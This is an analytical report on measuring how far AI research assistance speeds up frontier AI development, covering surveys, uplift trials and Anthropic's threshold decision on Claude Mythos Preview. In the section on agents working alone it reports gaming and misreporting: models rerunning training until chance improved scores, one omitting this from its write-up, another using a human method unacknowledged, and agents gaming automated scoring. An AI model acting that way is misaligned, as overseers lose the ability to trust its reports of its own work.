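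Real developers would almost certainly have acted differently without AI. Leading AI companies were already increasing their total staff two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, according to Epoch AI figures in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. A company without AI assistants would have had even more reason to hire, and the extra hiring would make AI's contribution smaller than the simple test suggests. But without AI's help, a company might have had worse models to sell and less money for chips, which would make AI's contribution larger. Nobody knows how far the two effects cancel out.

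Medical researchers have to deal with responses like these when they estimate how much disease a risk factor causes. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, studied ten risk factors for stroke, some of which affect others, as when a better diet lowers blood pressure. They drew a diagram of which factors influence which, then simulated how removing one would change the rest. A regulator could do the same for AI, hiring and chip purchases, but would have data from only a handful of companies, all of which had adopted AI at about the same time, whereas the stroke study had data on patients and healthy people from 32 countries.

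Ferguson and colleagues also point out that "removing" a risk factor technically means comparing the real population with one in which the factor never existed. For AI research assistance, this would mean imagining years of different hiring, investment and products. A regulator could instead ask how much a developer's pace would fall over the next three months if it switched off its AI assistants but kept its current staff and chips. Holding staff and chips fixed is fairly realistic over three months, because the developer couldn't hire many people or build a data centre in that time. The developer could also try switching off the assistants for a few randomly chosen teams. Over three years, holding staff and chips fixed makes little sense, because no company would keep paying for chips that its staff had no time to use.

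## Measuring research speedup instead of capability gains

A rule could limit how much AI speeds up research rather than how much the next model improves. OpenAI's High level already works roughly this way, because it depends on how much help researchers get. Such a rule needs no capability index, and a developer can start measuring once its staff have used a new model for a few weeks. But "speedup" has several meanings, and the same AI system can have a speedup of 10 by one and 1.3 by another.

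### From tasks to progress

The speedup on a task is how many times longer it would have taken without AI. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used 5,305 records of seven METR employees working with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. Comparing these estimates with the time the staff actually spent gave speedups of about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. These figures exclude work the staff did without the agent.

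Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defined labour speedup in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*. A labour speedup of 4 means that AI is as useful to the company as having its employees work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking, while using no AI newer than January 2023. The definition limits spending on running the AI to the total salary bill, since a company could otherwise raise its speedup just by buying more computing time. Working four times as fast is worth more than having four times as many staff, so a rule would have to specify which one it uses.

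The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI progress runs with AI research assistance than without it. It is usually the smallest of the three, because AI progress also depends on chips. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt gives a rough formula for converting labour speedup into a progress multiplier:

software progress = labour speedup^0.55 × compute^0.45

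progress multiplier = 2/3 × software progress + 1/3.

Here compute means chips for experiments, measured as a multiple of the original amount. The second line reflects Greenblatt's guess that a third of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't speed up.

Suppose AI makes coding ten times as fast, and coding used to take half of a researcher's time. A week's work now takes 0.5/10 + 0.5 = 0.55 weeks, for a labour speedup of about 1.8. With the same chips, software progress runs 1.8^0.55 = 1.4 times as fast. The progress multiplier is then 2/3 × 1.4 + 1/3, or about 1.3.

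People also choose different work when AI makes it faster. If AI builds a dashboard in an hour that would have taken a researcher two days, the task speedup is huge, but the researcher might never have thought it worth two days. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about both speed and value. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast, but the median answers to three questions about the value of their work were only between 1.4 and 2.

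Some of AI's contributions, such as generating and grading training data, don't resemble anything employees did before. A commenter on Greenblatt's original post asked whether a company could have built an equally good reasoning model if its staff worked twice as fast but couldn't use AI for these tasks. If not, the fairly weak models that helped to train the first reasoning models may already have had a labour speedup above 2. Greenblatt replied that the measure should count only work that employees would do or typically do. The commenter pointed out that a model could then start a feedback loop by mass-producing practice environments while its measured speedup stayed below 2. Under one suggested fix, a company would meet the threshold with either a labour speedup of 2 or overall progress 1.5 times as fast. This would cover such cases, but the company would still have to measure overall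 progress.

### Anthropic's fourfold figure

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much output as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic found this plausible but expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

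Anthropic nevertheless put its overall progress multiplier below 2, mainly because promising ideas still need testing on large amounts of compute. It estimated that reaching a multiplier of 2 through staff productivity alone would take a gain roughly ten times as large as the one it had observed. Anthropic did not publish its formula, but these figures allow a rough reconstruction. Suppose the progress multiplier *m* is a fixed power of the productivity gain *u*:

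*m* = *u*^*θ*.

If a 40-fold gain gives a multiplier of 2, then *θ* = ln 2 / ln 40, or about 0.19. A fourfold gain then gives 4^0.19, or about 1.3, so AI would have been making Anthropic's progress about 30 percent faster. The exponent and the 1.3 are derived here, not reported by Anthropic. These calculations assume that compute stayed the same, that "roughly" ten times means exactly ten, that the survey measured the productivity gain Anthropic used in its calculation, and that the same exponent applies to gains up to 40-fold.

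The multiplier is not very sensitive to the figure of ten. It would still be between about 1.2 and 1.4 if the required gain were five or twenty times the observed one. The shape of the curve has a larger effect. Taking the harmonic mean of labour and compute with equal weights gives a multiplier of 1.95 for a 40-fold gain, which fits Anthropic's statement almost as well. But it gives 1.6 for a fourfold gain, so AI would have added twice as much to the pace as under the power law.

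Some evidence supports the lower figure. Commenters on *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* on the forum LessWrong cited an earlier Anthropic survey in which 16 employees estimated their productivity gains from Claude Opus 4.6. The median estimate was a doubling and the mean was about 2.5-fold. With an exponent of 0.19, these give multipliers of 1.14 and 1.19. In a podcast released that February, Amodei guessed that coding models were giving a total speedup of perhaps 15 to 20 percent, up from about 5 percent six months earlier. His guess is close to those multipliers, but he may have relied on the same impressions as the staff, and he didn't define "total".

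### Greenblatt's objection

Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Mythos Preview had given Anthropic a labour speedup of 4. Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that the speedup was about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone, and thought most well-informed employees would also put it closer to 1.5 than to 4. Some respondents to Anthropic's survey may have estimated how much slower their current tasks would be without AI, which overstates the gain if they would not have done those tasks without it. Anthropic at first published almost nothing about the survey, not even the question, but gave more detail in a later system card, which Greenblatt welcomed.

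A labour speedup of 4 would have moved Greenblatt's median forecast for AI that automates coding from about four years away to 1.3 years away. It would also have put Anthropic close to its own threshold, a multiplier of 2. Under Greenblatt's formula, a speedup of 4 gives a multiplier of about 1.75, and a speedup of 5.3 gives 2. As Greenblatt understood it, the AI Futures Project's model would require a speedup of about 8 to reach 2. Both 5.3 and 8 are far below the 40 that Anthropic's statement implies.

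Greenblatt considers any exponent on labour from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table applies this range, and the power law derived from Anthropic's statement, to three estimates of labour speedup, with experimental compute held fixed. The middle estimate, 2.5, comes from an analysis of Anthropic's code by METR's Thomas Kwa.

| Conversion | Multiplier if labour speedup is 1.55 | If it is 2.5 | If it is 4 | Labour speedup needed for a multiplier of 2 |
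|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law derived from Anthropic's statement | 1.09 | 1.19 | 1.30 | 40 |
| Greenblatt, exponent 0.3 | 1.09 | 1.21 | 1.34 | 21 |
| Greenblatt, exponent 0.55 | 1.18 | 1.44 | 1.76 | 5.3 |
| Greenblatt, exponent 0.7 | 1.24 | 1.60 | 2.09 | 3.7 |

Only one of the twelve combinations, the highest labour speedup with the highest exponent, puts the multiplier above 2. Anthropic's conclusion that it was below its threshold in April therefore holds up fairly well, even though its fourfold figure does not. Greenblatt's preferred figures give a multiplier of 1.18, lower than Anthropic's 1.3.

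The disagreement is about how much warning the company would get. If the labour speedup tripled from each starting point, Greenblatt's multiplier would rise to 1.9, just short of the threshold, while Anthropic's would rise only to 1.6. A company that used the flatter curve could think it was several model generations away from the threshold when it was only one away.

### Estimating labour speedup from code

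Company records offer a way to estimate labour speedup without asking anyone how productive they feel. In July 2026, Kwa did this with the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic, treating research output as a combination of code and everything else a researcher does:

output = code^*β* × other work^(1 − *β*).

Here *β* is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. If AI multiplies code by *M* and leaves other work unchanged, the labour speedup is

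*U* = *M*^*β*.

Kwa set *β* at one half, roughly the median of the answers colleagues and others had given, so *U* = 8^0.5, or about 2.8. If AI also made other work 1.3 times as fast, the estimate would rise to 3.2.

The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between code and other work, but *U* hardly depends on that assumption when code output increases eightfold. With an elasticity of 0.5, researchers would shift away from coding to tasks that had become bottlenecks. To produce eight times as much code, they would need AI to make coding about 23 times as fast, and *U* would be 2.75. With an elasticity of 2, researchers would spend 83 percent of their time coding, at 4.8 times the old speed, and *U* would be 2.91.

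This stability occurs only when the increase in code is close to 7.4-fold (*e*²). With the 45-fold figure from Anthropic's November prospectus, the same model gives a labour speedup of 6.7 at an elasticity of 1, but 3.7 at 0.5 and 12 at 2. With Greenblatt's preferred exponent, 3.7 is well below the speedup needed to double progress, and 12 is far above it. The method was most precise when Kwa used it, but within months it had become a poor basis for a threshold.

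It also relies on a line of code being worth as much as before. AI tends to write longer code for the same job, 1.2 to 2.6 times as long in a METR experiment from early 2025. People also write code they barely need, such as a web page showing how the parts of a project depend on one another, and some write more code just because it has become fun. Kwa adjusted for AI helping more with low-stakes code than with important code, which lowered the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. Adding a mid-range correction for longer code lowered it to between 1.8 and 2.1.

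Kwa's central estimate was about 2.5, with a figure below 2 considered unlikely, though others at METR disagreed. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing how its researchers now divide their time and how much of the new code they use.

### More code, few extra releases

The best evidence on how much extra code matters comes from outside the AI companies. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. It compared developers who adopted an AI tool with similarly active developers from the same week a year earlier, because many current developers who seem not to use AI may be using it privately.

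With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. Commits, which are sets of changes saved together, rose by 180 percent. The number of projects developers worked on rose by 50 percent, and the number of finished versions they released rose by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller gains at later stages to human bottlenecks, such as reviewing code. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which makes the two strong complements. More new apps also appeared in the major app stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any store.

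Anthropic has noticed the same bottleneck. It reports that human code review now delays work and that staff come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

A low elasticity alone does not explain the gap between these findings and Kwa's estimate. Even with an elasticity of 0.3, an eightfold increase in code gives a labour speedup of 2.6 in Kwa's model, because Kwa assumes that people would not write so much code unless it was worth their time. If a 17-fold increase in code leads to only 30 percent more releases, either much of the code adds little or each release now contains a lot more. Demirer and colleagues could measure quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads, so they cannot fully rule out that releases improved.

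An AI company also differs from a typical GitHub developer. It can move staff to whatever is holding up the work, and much of its code runs an experiment once and never goes into a product. The 30 percent figure makes it risky to infer a large progress multiplier from lines of code, but because of these differences it isn't an estimate of Anthropic's own multiplier.

### Using a speedup as the limit

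The main advantage of a speedup limit is that speedup can be measured earlier than capability gains. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, and the survey took place in March, before anyone could have tested a successor built with its help. The median estimate had doubled since the survey on Opus 4.6, although the two surveys differed in size and perhaps in wording. In September, Anthropic still saw no sustained doubling of its progress attributable to AI. If the rise in the survey figure was real, it gave about eight months' warning of the crossing that Anthropic declared in November.

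The survey figures are weak evidence, however. In a randomised trial in early 2025, developers overestimated the effect of AI on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. In METR's 2026 survey, METR staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the trial's result. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and was confident both were exaggerating. Whether a company complies can also depend on how the question is worded. The median respondent would exceed a limit of 2 on speed but not on value.

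METR recommends asking about value rather than speed, and asking managers or productivity researchers instead of the people doing the work. Greenblatt would rather survey employees who have thought carefully about the definitions, even if they are not a representative sample, and would like an outside organisation to run the survey. METR also suggests asking employees what payment they would accept to give up AI for a month, then taking it away from some of them, which would give people a reason to answer carefully. When METR asked a hypothetical version of the question, the median respondent was willing to give up 29 percent of their salary to keep AI for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because employers get most of the benefit.

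These methods no longer need the missing score *C*₀, but they all still compare the present with a hypothetical week of work without AI, which is getting harder to imagine or observe. METR (2026) reported in February that a growing share of developers did not want to do half of their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks of their own choosing. Between 30 and 50 percent said they were withholding some tasks from the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. The withheld tasks are probably those where AI helps most.

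A regulator also has to choose which speedup to limit. A limit on task speedup would catch companies whose AI does trivial jobs very quickly. A limit on the progress multiplier comes closest to measuring the feedback loop, but it depends on the disputed conversion from labour to progress. Labour speedup is probably the best early warning, because it covers the whole job and needs no assumption about chips. But, as with OpenAI's High level, a company short of chips could cross the limit with little change in its pace of progress.

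Progress can also be very fast without exceeding a speedup limit. Kwa considers a company whose experimental compute grows eightfold in two years while its labour speedup reaches 3.5. With Greenblatt's exponents, its research would run about five times as fast as before, but AI's help alone would only double its speed. The company would therefore only just reach a limit of 2 on AI's contribution.

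## What experiments show about AI's contribution

An experiment can have people work without AI, rather than imagine a week without it as they do in staff surveys. In an uplift trial, an experimenter randomly chooses which people or tasks get AI and compares the results with those that don't. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) says "uplift" usually means a change in human performance attributable to AI access, but prefers other terms because the word implies an improvement.

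Most of the figures that AI companies publish come from before-and-after comparisons rather than randomised trials. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's researchers more than doubled their output of tokens (the pieces of text that models process) with GPT-5.6. But the company may also have bought chips or set tighter deadlines over the same months, and the figure would include those effects. In a randomised trial, such changes affect the groups with and without AI alike, so the group without AI shows roughly what the other group would have done without it. The estimate of AI's effect becomes more precise as the number of people or tasks grows.

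### Developers who were slower than they thought

The best-known uplift trial in software, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), is now mainly of historical interest. METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, which averaged about two hours, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. At the time, this mostly meant a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

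The trial measured

*S* = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time with AI forbidden) − 1.

Across 246 tasks, developers took 19 percent longer with AI, so *S* was +19 percent. If AI had halved the time, *S* would have been −50 percent. The developers had forecast that AI would save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. Experts in economics had predicted a time saving of 39 percent, and experts in machine learning had predicted 38 percent.

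Earlier trials had found that AI cut the time for coding tasks by 21 to 56 percent, but the experimenters had chosen the tasks, such as writing a very simple web server. The developers in Becker and colleagues' study knew their projects better than any model could, and they accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. They also wrote 47 percent more lines of code per forecasted hour of work with AI, so a company that measured output by lines of code would have recorded a large gain on the same tasks.

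Even this trial was noisy. In the raw data, tasks with AI took 34 percent longer, but by chance they were also slightly harder. Becker and colleagues used the developers' forecasts to correct for this, which reduced the estimated slowdown to 19 percent, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent.

### When people won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together supplied more than 800 tasks. With AI, the original developers now took 18 percent less time (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and the new ones took 4 percent less (interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

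METR thinks both estimates are probably too low, because the developers and tasks with the most to gain from AI were the most likely to be missing from the trial. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably deterred some people.

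Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide most of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. AI cuts seven of them to 9 hours each and the other three to 1 hour each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 66. If the developer withholds the three tasks where AI helps most, the measured saving is 10 percent instead of 34 percent.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6 percent speedup overall and 12 percent for tasks where the developers had expected AI to save a lot of time. The largest estimated speedup for a single developer was 25 percent. These figures suggest that AI's benefit was very uneven, but they exclude the tasks that developers kept out of the trial to avoid having to do them without AI, and reanalysing the remaining tasks can't correct for that.

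The problem gets worse as AI improves, so this kind of trial becomes less reliable as an AI company gets closer to a threshold. METR has considered shorter trials with higher pay, and randomising software developers instead of tasks. Randomising developers stops them from withholding individual tasks, but it gives them more reason to refuse to take part and makes the estimate less precise. An AI company could instead assign its own employees to the trial, and could give the comparison group last year's model instead of no AI. Fewer people would object, but the trial would then measure only what the newer model adds.

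### Trials on machine-learning research

No leading developer appears to have published a randomised trial of AI assistance in its own research. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose comparing people alone, AI alone and mixed teams on AI research tasks. They rate this as only moderately feasible because skilled participants are expensive and the mixed teams need standard rules for working with AI. They also warn that results from different years may not be comparable, because human participants vary more than models do.

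*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the closest published trial, randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea for a language-model research project that came from either a human expert or a model. The researchers carried out the projects, and other experts then reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas came from.

Before the experiments, reviewers rated the models' ideas 6.00 for effectiveness and the human ideas 4.83, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). Afterward, the ratings fell to 4.13 and 4.78. The final difference was not statistically significant, but the ratings of the models' ideas had fallen significantly more. This design isolates the value of an AI's idea when people do the rest of the work. The models are old, but the result is still a reason not to measure AI's contribution by counting suggestions that sound promising.

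### Removing what AI found

Another kind of experiment tests the AI's contribution directly, so nobody has to work without AI. In a removal experiment, researchers take an AI-found improvement out of the training method, retrain the model with everything else unchanged, and compare the two models. When the improvement only saves time, they can run the old and new versions side by side.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is a system in which language models propose changes to a program and automatic tests select the best versions. In 2025, the company reported that AlphaEvolve had produced a 23 percent speedup in a kernel used to train its Gemini models. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip, in this case multiplying large tables of numbers. The faster kernel cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent.

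The two figures differ so much because the kernel accounted for only about a twentieth of the training time. If Google used the time saved to train for longer, it would get about 1 percent more effective compute. At the 35-fold annual growth behind Anthropic's old threshold, that equals about one day of progress.

This is about as clear as a measured contribution gets, but it compares the new kernel with the old one, not with what Google's engineers would have built without AlphaEvolve. If they would have found the same improvement a month later, AlphaEvolve contributed only one month of the saving. The comparison also leaves out whatever else the engineers did with the time they saved. And companies tend to publish their successes, so a list of such results is a poor measure of AI's total contribution, as METR noted in July 2026.

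Removing improvements one at a time can also mislead. Suppose AI finds two fixes for the same problem, and either is enough. Removing just one makes no difference, so AI seems to have contributed nothing, even though removing both would bring the problem back. A developer would therefore have to remove all of AI's improvements together. This requires a record of which ones came from AI, though many will have come from a person and a model working together.

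Retraining a leading model without the improvements AI contributed could also cost as much as training it did originally. Smaller models are much cheaper to retrain, but an improvement can save far more compute at large scale than at small scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found with the transformer.

The gain measured in a small-scale test also depends on the baseline. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), an automated search found a way to train a small language model in 19.7 minutes, compared with 35.9 for a standard recipe. Measured this way, the AI's gain includes any improvements to the standard recipe that people had already made and the AI rediscovered. Prime Intellect, a company that ran a similar contest in 2026, used a harder standard by also comparing agents with the human record. The baseline took 3,290 training steps and the record was 2,600, so the company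 could report how much of the 690-step gap each agent closed. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the other models, but no agent found a fundamentally new method.

### Agents working alone

A third design gives an agent a research problem and compares its work with what people achieved. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes such a test by Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared their results with a technique people had recently invented, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing that technique or had internet access.

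On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain. But Sol's method made training much slower, and Epoch AI put the figure at 15 percent after adjusting for this and excluding gains from outside the rules. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation gave a better score, and Sol didn't mention the repeats in its write-up. A developer that relied on its agents' own reports to measure their contribution could badly overestimate it.

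Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still fell short of the human result. GPT-6 Astra did best, using a partial version of the human method without acknowledging it. This suggests that carrying out an idea was a bottleneck, as well as coming up with one.

The 15 percent figure doesn't measure AI's share of progress, because Epoch AI chose a human method already known to work. Another group of people with the same 3,000 hours might also have found nothing, so a fair comparison would need several new human teams. The test also covers only one problem and gives the agents no human colleagues.

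In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues set a less clearly defined task. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each one. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall.

The agents did all the engineering without help. But they tested their hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and left over half of the model budget unspent. When automated reviewers pointed out weaknesses, the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same ways.

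The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Blind peer review would avoid this bias but is unreliable in other ways. When a leading AI conference had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if they were reviewed again. Under Kirgis and colleagues' method, people who know the question well read the papers much more closely, but the method covers only two papers.

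Agents do much better when a computer can score the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for training methods that reduce faults such as deception. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. Starting the agents from human ideas didn't improve the results, so the human contribution on this task was close to zero. Anthropic also found automated research practical on problems where outcomes can be graded, though its agents gamed the scoring in unexpected ways.

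These tests show how far AI can replace people on a given task, which is most relevant to thresholds based on full automation, such as OpenAI's Critical level. They are a poor measure of how much AI helps people. For example, if engineering takes half of a researcher's time and an agent does all of it, the researcher can do twice as much research, even if every paper the agent wrote alone would be rejected.

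### Why faster tasks don't add up to a better model

Even a perfect trial of individual tasks would not measure *C* − *C*₀, the capability gain due to AI. One reason is that a person in a trial can draw on resources that the whole company would have to share if everyone had AI. In the harmonic-mean example, tripling a company's research labour with AI raised the pace only to 1.5, because the number of chips stayed the same. But if only one researcher has AI, that researcher can borrow enough chips to have three times as many as before, and their own pace triples.

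Tasks also differ greatly in how much they matter. If AI halves the time for 49 routine jobs but doesn't help with the one experiment that improves the next model, a trial would show a time saving of about half, while the model might be no better. AI can also save little time on average but find one method that greatly improves training.

Trials that time individual tasks can understate AI's effect too. Some of the developers METR studied worked on something else while an agent was busy. If an agent takes as long as a person would on each task, but one person can supervise four agents at once, the time per task stays the same even though the person completes four times as many tasks. Timing tasks also misses projects that people would not have started without AI.

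### A trial of whole teams

A better trial would randomise whole research teams for several months and judge them by the improvements they find. A company could sort 32 teams of four into pairs doing similar work, then randomly give one team in each pair the newest AI and the other a model from a year earlier. Every team would get the same total compute, including what it uses to run AI, so that gains from extra compute would not be mistaken for gains from AI.

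After six months, staff who don't know which team found what would add each team's improvements to a standard training method and measure how much compute they save at several model sizes. The company would then train two medium-sized models, one for each group, using everything that group found. The difference between their scores would be much closer to *C* − *C*₀ than any measure of time saved would be. It would still be an approximation, because each group has only half the staff, and code and ideas from the teams with newer AI would reach the others.

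The main statistical problem is that research results are very uneven. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of teams needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 16 × (*s*/*d*)².

Here *d* is the difference to detect and *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much results vary between teams in the same group. Both are fractions of the comparison group's average result. The table assumes that results vary equally in both groups and leaves out the extra precision from pairing.

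| True effect of the newer AI | Teams per group if *s* = 1 | Teams per group if *s* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Results double | 16 | 64 |
| 1.5 times the results | 64 | 256 |
| 1.3 times the results | 178 | 711 |

With 32 teams, the company could detect a doubling only if results vary no more than in the middle column. Those teams would require 128 researchers, about as many as answered Anthropic's survey on Mythos Preview. A regulator with a threshold of 2 would need to distinguish a doubling from a 50% increase, which would take at least 64 teams in each group.

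*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports on a trial in which 153 novices attempted a sequence of laboratory tasks with AI or with only the internet. The trial was too small for its most important outcome, completion of the whole sequence. About four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed it, so even a large benefit from AI could have gone unnoticed. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that success rates for single tasks made differences easier to detect, but were a less direct guide to success in the whole sequence. Short trials of AI research face the same trade-off between detecting differences and measuring the outcome that matters most.

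METR paid developers $150 an hour in its 2025 trial, or about $74,000 in total. Paying 128 researchers at that rate for six months would cost about $20 million, excluding chips. An AI company already pays its researchers, so its main loss would be research progress. If the newer AI doubles a team's results, withholding it from half the teams for six months would reduce the company's research output by a quarter, equivalent to more than six weeks' work. If the newer AI adds only 30 percent, the loss is about three weeks' work. A company close to the threshold would therefore lose the most research by running the trial.

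The results could also be out of date by the time they arrive. METR noted after the biology trial that in-depth studies often don't fit into commercial release cycles. *Evaluating an AI-Powered Research Development Tool for Academic Productivity and Well-being* (2026), a trial with academic researchers, is registered to run from February 2026 to June 2028. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would double eight times in that period.

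A company could get faster answers by giving each new model to a random half of its teams for the first month. This would be a small burden, and Anthropic already delays the use of new models for capabilities research by 14 days. But a month is short for research, and each new model may add only a modest amount. Detecting a 20 percent improvement in results would take about 400 teams in each group, even with *s* = 1. The company would have to combine results from many releases or pool its results with other companies.

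## How Anthropic attributed the jump to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic had to decide without such an experiment whether Claude Mythos Preview had crossed the company's threshold. It had benchmark scores, interviews, staff surveys and several weeks' experience of using the model. The scores suggested that Anthropic's pace of progress might have more than doubled, but the company concluded that AI research assistance was not the reason.

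### How big the jump was

Anthropic's capability index, the AECI, is its own version of Epoch AI's index. Anthropic calculated it from about 300 models, mostly in Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks. Because most of the benchmarks are internal, outsiders can repeat the method with public scores but cannot reproduce the result. Few benchmarks were hard enough to test Claude Mythos Preview properly, so the error bars on its score were large. Anthropic was most uncertain about the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could have made the model look stronger or weaker.

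Anthropic looked for an acceleration by fitting two lines to the index, with the break at each of its three previous models in turn. The slope after the break was 1.86 to 4.3 times the slope before it. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the index rose by 15.5 points a year before it and 28.8 after it. With the break at Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 15.7 and 67.4. The policy's threshold is a doubling, so the ratio was above or below it depending on which break Anthropic used.

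The highest ratio depends on just the two months between the announcements of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. An independent analyst calculated that 67.4 points a year would amount to about 8.6 months of ordinary progress in those two months, but read the two models' scores off Anthropic's chart as roughly 153 and 161, a gain that would normally take about six months. The ratio also depends heavily on the announcement date. It would have been about 2.9 if Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, and more than 8 if it had done so a month earlier.

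Nine days later, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic used a less volatile measure of the jump. It fitted a single line to its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. The line rose 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead of schedule. Announcing the model a month later would have changed this lead by only a month. If Opus 4.6 was on the line, Anthropic made the two months of progress the trend predicted plus five more, or about seven months of progress in two, which is closer to the independent estimate than the five-month lead suggests.

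### Four reasons for not blaming AI

Anthropic regards the overall pace of progress mainly as a way to rule out that the threshold has been crossed, because if progress has not sped up, AI cannot have sped it up. This reasoning didn't fit the policy then in force, under which a company could cross the threshold even if progress stayed steady, as long as AI was only making up for a slowdown. The flaw made no difference in April, because the index showed an acceleration and Anthropic had to explain it.

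The most direct evidence came from interviews with the people behind the advances Anthropic could identify, who confirmed that they had made them without significant help from the AI models of the time. If they are right, most of the jump would have happened anyway. But researchers may remember having an idea and forget how much an AI assistant helped set up and debug the experiments that tested it. Faster experiments bring an advance forward even when the idea is human. People can also overestimate AI's help, as developers in METR's first trial did when they wrongly thought it had saved them time. The interviews also don't cover gains that Anthropic couldn't trace.

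Outsiders cannot check any of this. Anthropic concedes that the interviews are the evidence it can least substantiate publicly, because the details of the advances are sensitive. It gave external reviewers more information, but its published account of external testing does not include their judgment on whether people or AI produced the gains.

METR later found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI had probably caused most of the acceleration. If the old trend was 13.6 points a year, that ratio adds about 12 points a year. The 5.8 points that Anthropic credits to people are nearly half of that, so the two views are compatible only if AI caused almost all of the rest. This comparison is approximate because METR used a different baseline period.

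Anthropic also pointed out that the index is retrospective. The slope up to Mythos Preview reflects the work that went into building it, so any AI help came from earlier models. The release dates support this, but it rules out only Mythos Preview as a source of that help. If the earlier models had doubled the company's pace, Anthropic would have met its speed threshold before Mythos Preview was finished. The finding could also only be provisional, because nobody had yet seen what Mythos Preview would contribute to its successors.

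The third reason was that a fourfold gain in staff productivity would less than double the pace of progress, though outsiders dispute this conversion. The explanation for the jump, however, depends on how much the earlier models had helped. In the survey on Opus 4.6, the median employee reported a doubling of productivity. Even with the highest exponent on labour that Greenblatt considers plausible, 0.7, a twofold labour speedup makes software progress about 1.6 times as fast. Overall progress is then only 1.4 times as fast, because a third of it comes from larger training runs in Greenblatt's formula. By the same formula, AI alone would have had to make staff more than three times as productive to produce even the lowest slope ratio, 1.86. This is probably the best argument for the April finding. Anyone can check the arithmetic, although it relies on employees' impressions of their own productivity.

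Finally, in the first weeks of internal use, staff made several claims that Mythos Preview had independently produced a major research contribution. When Anthropic followed up, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In others, reconstructing the full timeline made it harder to say who had contributed what.

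Anthropic acknowledges a selection effect, since it investigated only claims that the model had done something impressive. That can correct exaggerations but cannot find contributions that nobody noticed. Reliably carrying out a person's plan is also AI research assistance and can speed up progress a great deal, so the investigation is stronger evidence against independent discovery than against acceleration. Anthropic didn't list the claims, so outsiders can't judge them.

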